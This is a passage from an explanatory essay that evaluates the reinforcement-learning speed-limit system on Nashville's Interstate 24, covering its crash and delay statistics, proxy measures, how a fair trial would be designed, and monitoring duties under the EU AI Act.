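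Traffic managers wanted this last guard so that they could easily explain the limits to motorists. An official told NewsChannel 5, a Nashville television station, that the limits would follow the speeds drivers were already going. But closeness to actual speed is a proxy for what the managers want, which is for drivers to trust the signs and slow down in time. A sign that copied the speed of the traffic beneath it would match perfectly but give drivers no warning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper on the deployment that the requirement rules out some limits designed to break up stop-and-go waves.

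The research group's anniversary announcement, CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, reports 70 million decisions and "98% effectiveness". The 98 per cent is the share of the policy's choices that went onto the signs without a correction from the guards, so an agent could reach it without preventing any crashes. The figure excludes signs with a maximum below 70 mph and includes quiet hours, when the right choice is nearly always 70. In the eastbound rush hour, the guards overrode 13.5 per cent of decisions.

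Before the launch on 8 March 2024, the agents ran for about ten weeks in an open loop. They received live sensor data and chose speed limits that drivers never saw. The engineers could check for strange choices and adjust the guards without putting anyone at risk. An open-loop trial can't show how drivers will respond, or whether their responses will create situations that are new to the agents.

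### Four results and their comparisons

The deployment paper reports that warning accuracy rose by 14 per cent and response delay fell by 75 per cent. It also reports 26 per cent fewer crashes and 50 per cent fewer secondary crashes, which happen in the disruption after an earlier crash. Only the first two results compare the agents with the controller they replaced.

| Result | Comparison | Period |
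|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings, 88.6 against 74.4 per cent | Old rule, running in the background on the same traffic | 15 weekday mornings, June 2024 |
| Response delay, 75 per cent shorter | Old rule | January to June 2024 |
| Crashes, 26 per cent fewer | The year before variable limits | June 2022 to June 2024 |
| Secondary crashes, 3.6 against 7.2 a month | The year before variable limits | June 2022 to June 2024 |

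Warning accuracy improved by 14 percentage points. When a driver slows below 30 mph between two signs, the warning counts as correct if the first sign showed 30. This measure is only partly independent of the reward, because the agents trained with a penalty for showing anything other than 30 in slow traffic. A sign showing 40 counts as a complete miss, even though it gives drivers some warning.

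However, this check used independent data from 276 cameras along four miles of the road, while the agents rely on roadside radar. When Zhang and colleagues scored the agents with the radar data instead, accuracy appeared to be 98.0 per cent. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, so a short slowdown can disappear from both the agents' input and the evaluation. But the radar data made the rate of false warnings look worse, at 8.0 per cent compared with 1.6 per cent from the cameras.

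To measure response delay, the researchers marked 546 unexpected slowdowns on charts of the radar data and timed how long each controller took to lower a speed limit. The old rule took 2.15 minutes on average. A 75 per cent reduction brings that to about half a minute, or one decision cycle. The traffic centre's staff typically logged an incident more than nine minutes after it began, and some of them now use the signs as an alarm. These are gains in detection, but neither measure records whether drivers slowed down.

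### Crashes in the first year

Zhang and colleagues grouped the crashes by whether the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit. For the year before the signs existed, they replayed the radar data to work out when a limit would have been reduced. So the 26 per cent figure does not mean that there were 26 per cent fewer crashes.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
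| Reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Normal limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The headline figure appears to add the 14 per cent fall in crashes under reduced speed limits to the 12 per cent rise under normal limits. The idea is sensible because, if crashes under normal limits show the underlying trend, crashes under reduced limits fell well below it. Traffic grew by 6.6 per cent between the two years, and crashes rose by about 9 and 19 per cent on two other interstates near Nashville. Although total crashes on Interstate 24 hardly changed, a federal summary, USDOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), announces a 14 per cent reduction in crashes on the corridor.

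The comparison is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the agents ran the signs for only the last 104 days of the later year. The old rule or an earlier version of the system ran them for the rest of it.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the signs from the effects of other changes. Over several years, the state also lengthened ramps, built emergency pull-offs and installed signs that close individual lanes. It chose this road partly because its crash rate was very high, and crashes tend to fall after an unusually bad period anyway. Splitting crashes by sign status could also show a success when nobody was safer, if lower limits moved some crashes from congested periods to free-flowing ones.

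Changes in reporting can hide a real effect. The state's own evaluation, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025), compared crashes detected by the cameras with official records over about five months. The traffic centre logged only 56 per cent of the crashes the cameras detected, and 36 per cent appeared in neither official database. After the signs went live, the share of crashes the centre logged rose by 7 per cent. If crashes had truly fallen by 7 per cent, the centre's count would therefore have stayed almost unchanged.

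### What chance alone can produce

Suppose a road has 100 crashes in the year before a new system and 74 in the year after. If crashes happen independently of one another, the standard deviation of a yearly count is roughly its square root, and for the difference between two counts it is

√(100 + 74) = 13.2

The fall of 26 is therefore about two standard deviations. If the system had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 20. The data are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about 45 per cent.

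The same calculation applies to the Interstate 24 figures. Over a year, crashes under reduced limits fell from about 221 to 190, a drop of only 1.5 standard deviations. Secondary crashes fell from about 86 to 43, or 3.8 standard deviations, so chance is a poor explanation for that drop. The formula accounts only for random variation, not for changes in traffic or reporting. It also underestimates how much yearly counts vary, because crashes cluster in bad weather.

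### Later evidence on crashes

Castro and Barbour compared each phase of the project with the average for the same months in earlier years, using the state's crash database:

| Phase | Crashes, earlier average | Crashes, after | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summer of variable limits, 2023 | 448 | 369 | 6 to 4 |
| Rule-based system, September 2023 to February 2024 | 827 | 822 | 14 to 17 |
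| Reinforcement learning agents, March to December 2024 | 1,528 | 1,283 | 27 to 30 |

Crashes fell by 16 per cent in the agents' phase, compared with 1 per cent in the winter before it and 18 per cent in the first summer, before the agents took over. The seasons also differ, so the table can't be used to rank the controllers. The estimated cost of crashes rose by 14 per cent in the agents' phase, from $236 million to $268 million. Castro and Barbour attribute this mainly to serious injuries, but at their own figure of about $1.25 million per serious injury, three more would add less than $4 million.

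Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, made a stronger comparison by using three other stretches of interstate around Nashville to predict how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the signs. They predicted 1,314 rear-end crashes and found 1,130, or 14.0 per cent fewer. Crashes that only damaged property were 3.8 per cent below the prediction.

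The result for rear-end crashes is the best evidence that the signs prevent crashes, because an early warning should stop drivers from running into the back of a queue. It is consistent with a Belgian study, cited by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, that found 20 per cent fewer rear-end collisions after variable limits were introduced. But most such systems follow simple rules, so the benefit may come from variable limits in general rather than from the AI that sets them, and Gu and Han did not compare algorithms. They also date the AI system to late summer 2025, more than a year later than the other accounts do.

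The evidence on serious injuries is much weaker because the counts are small and the published figures conflict. The reported reduction is 18.1 per cent, but the table lists 34 serious-injury crashes against a prediction of 29.3, which would be a rise of 16 per cent. The reported reduction is correct only if the 34 should be 24.

The fall in secondary crashes did not last. Gu and Han counted 97 in the year before the signs, 78 in the first year with them and 96 in the second, when the agents were in charge throughout. The total fell from 213 in the two years before the signs to 174 in the two years after, a drop of 18.3 per cent, although they report 13.8 per cent in their summary. Both figures are far below the 50 per cent from the first year, a difference of about two standard deviations. The two teams identified secondary crashes in different ways and used different records, which may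 explain part of the gap.

### Longer delays

Speed makes up half the weight in the agents' reward, yet traffic became slower. Gu and Han found that median rush-hour delay per mile rose by 9.8 per cent eastbound and 41.4 per cent westbound after the signs began operating. Congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer.

Some of this delay would have happened anyway, because westbound journeys had already been getting about three minutes longer each year. In the second year with the signs, they became a minute shorter. But the simulations had also predicted longer queues with variable limits than without them, so the signs may have caused part of the delay. Better limits might avoid that part. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) modelled eight congested days on a short section of the same road and calculated that ideal speed limits could have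 removed 58.5 per cent of the delay.

Whether the extra delay is worth accepting depends on how many injuries the signs prevent, and the two cost-benefit studies treat the delay differently. Castro and Barbour estimate $4.98 of benefit for each dollar spent, including a small saving from reduced delay, even though their own tables show longer journeys in the agents' phase. Gu and Han estimate $1.13. They found that delay had increased and claimed no savings from it, but they did not subtract its cost, so their evaluation leaves out a harm, as a misspecified reward can.

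### Beijing's signals

According to published results, average speed rose by about 21 per cent and a congestion index fell by about 19 per cent with Beijing's AI-timed signals, which may not use reinforcement learning.

The speed and congestion figures probably measure nearly the same thing. Congestion indices usually compare journey times with those on an empty road. If speeds rise by 21 per cent, the same journeys take 17 per cent less time, so most of the fall in such an index follows from the rise in speed. A second measure is a useful check only if it can change independently of the first.

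Neither figure covers crashes or pedestrians, and an average over many roads can hide slower traffic on side streets. Suppose 950 of 1,000 drivers speed up from 20 to 25 kilometres an hour, while the other 50, all on side streets, slow from 20 to 10. The average speed still rises by 21 per cent. To rule out these problems, the city would have to publish the longest waits on each approach, pedestrian waiting times at crossings and crash counts alongside the speeds.

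Nashville's results are more informative than Beijing's, although they look less impressive. Outside evaluators examined harms that the agents' reward omits and published figures that reflect badly on the system.

### Comparing controllers on the same road

Tennessee's transport department did not want to take the signs away from drivers once they were working, so the evaluators could not switch them off for comparison. The department could still test the agents fairly against the old rule by randomly assigning each week to one or the other. Drivers would have variable limits throughout, and differences in weather, season and crash reporting would tend to even out.

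How long this would take depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose the agents reduce some kind of crash by a fraction d. To have a four in five chance of seeing a difference of two standard deviations, the test has to run until the old rule has accumulated about

N = 7.8 × (2 − d) / d²

crashes of that kind. After the signs went live, Castro and Barbour's annual rates were 1,679 crashes, 33 with serious injuries and 8 with deaths. At those rates, the test would need:

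| True difference between the controllers | Crashes needed under the old rule | Time needed under each controller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer crashes of any kind | 1,490 | 11 months |
| 26% fewer serious-injury crashes | 200 | 6 years |
| 50% fewer fatal crashes | 47 | 6 years |
| 10% fewer serious-injury crashes | 1,490 | 45 years |

Alternating between the agents and the old rule each week for about two years could show whether the agents prevent more crashes. Data from a single road can't show within a reasonable time whether the agents slightly change the number of serious injuries. Several cities would have to pool their results to detect that, which is possible only if they count the same things in the same way.

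For quicker feedback, operators need a substitute such as hard braking near the end of a queue, which the cameras on Interstate 24 could measure. Hard braking is also a proxy, so it has to stay out of training. Differences in speed between sensors would be a worse choice, because the agent controlling the signs is already rewarded for smoothing them out.

### What institutions can require

An agency can require its contractor to name the outcome measures before launch and keep them out of training. The measures should also stay out of decisions about which software version to release, because repeatedly choosing versions by a measure can have the same effect as training on it. The Interstate 24 team had made 16 releases by December 2024.

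Choosing the measures in advance also prevents people from picking the most flattering one afterwards. Sources give five different figures for the fall in crashes on one Tennessee road, each covering a different period or type of crash. The Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT, 2023) announced 25 per cent fewer crashes after two months. Roads & Bridges' *Tennessee DOT Smart Corridor Sees Decline in Crashes* (2024) reports that, after a year, crashes that hurt or killed someone were down 8.5 per cent. The deployment paper gives 26 per cent, the federal summary 14 per cent and the state's final report 7 per cent.

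A staged rollout limits the harm while evidence accumulates. The Nashville agents ran in simulation, then in an open loop, and then on the whole corridor at once. A more cautious plan would have started with a few miles and set conditions for expanding, such as no increase in hard braking. A short stretch has too few crashes to prove that a system is safe, but a major failure like a blocked ramp would show up within hours.

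Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports in 2022 to record such decisions. A Reward Report documents what a system optimises, why its designers chose that measure, what they left out and how they will monitor the effects. The operators update it whenever the system or its surroundings change. For Interstate 24, it would record that the reward does not count crashes, that the agent was trained on the assumption of 5 per cent compliance, and that the speed-matching guard is there to make limits easy to explain. It would also specify which results should trigger a review.

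Those triggers need the same arithmetic as the crash counts. If a road normally has nine fatal crashes a year, a trigger of 15 would cause a false alarm about one year in 24. But if the system made fatal crashes 50 per cent more common, the trigger would miss the increase in about six years out of ten. A threshold for deaths therefore needs to be used alongside thresholds for more frequent events.

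The European Union's AI Act makes some monitoring a legal duty. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that serve as safety components in managing road traffic. Variable speed limits that warn drivers of queues would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a signal controller that only reduces delay would qualify. That may depend on whether its failure could endanger people.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The operator must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and alert the provider to risks. Providers must report a serious incident as soon as they establish that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of it, or 10 days if somebody has died.

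The duty to report incidents suits sudden failures, such as a controller that shows 70 mph at the back of a queue. If a policy makes crashes 10 per cent more common, nobody could trace any single crash to it. Only monitoring performance, which is a separate duty, could reveal the increase, and the Act leaves the provider considerable freedom to choose what to measure. A provider could report speed and queue length for years without learning whether more people were getting hurt.

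These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Until then, a European city that wants outcome measures from its supplier has to write them into the contract.
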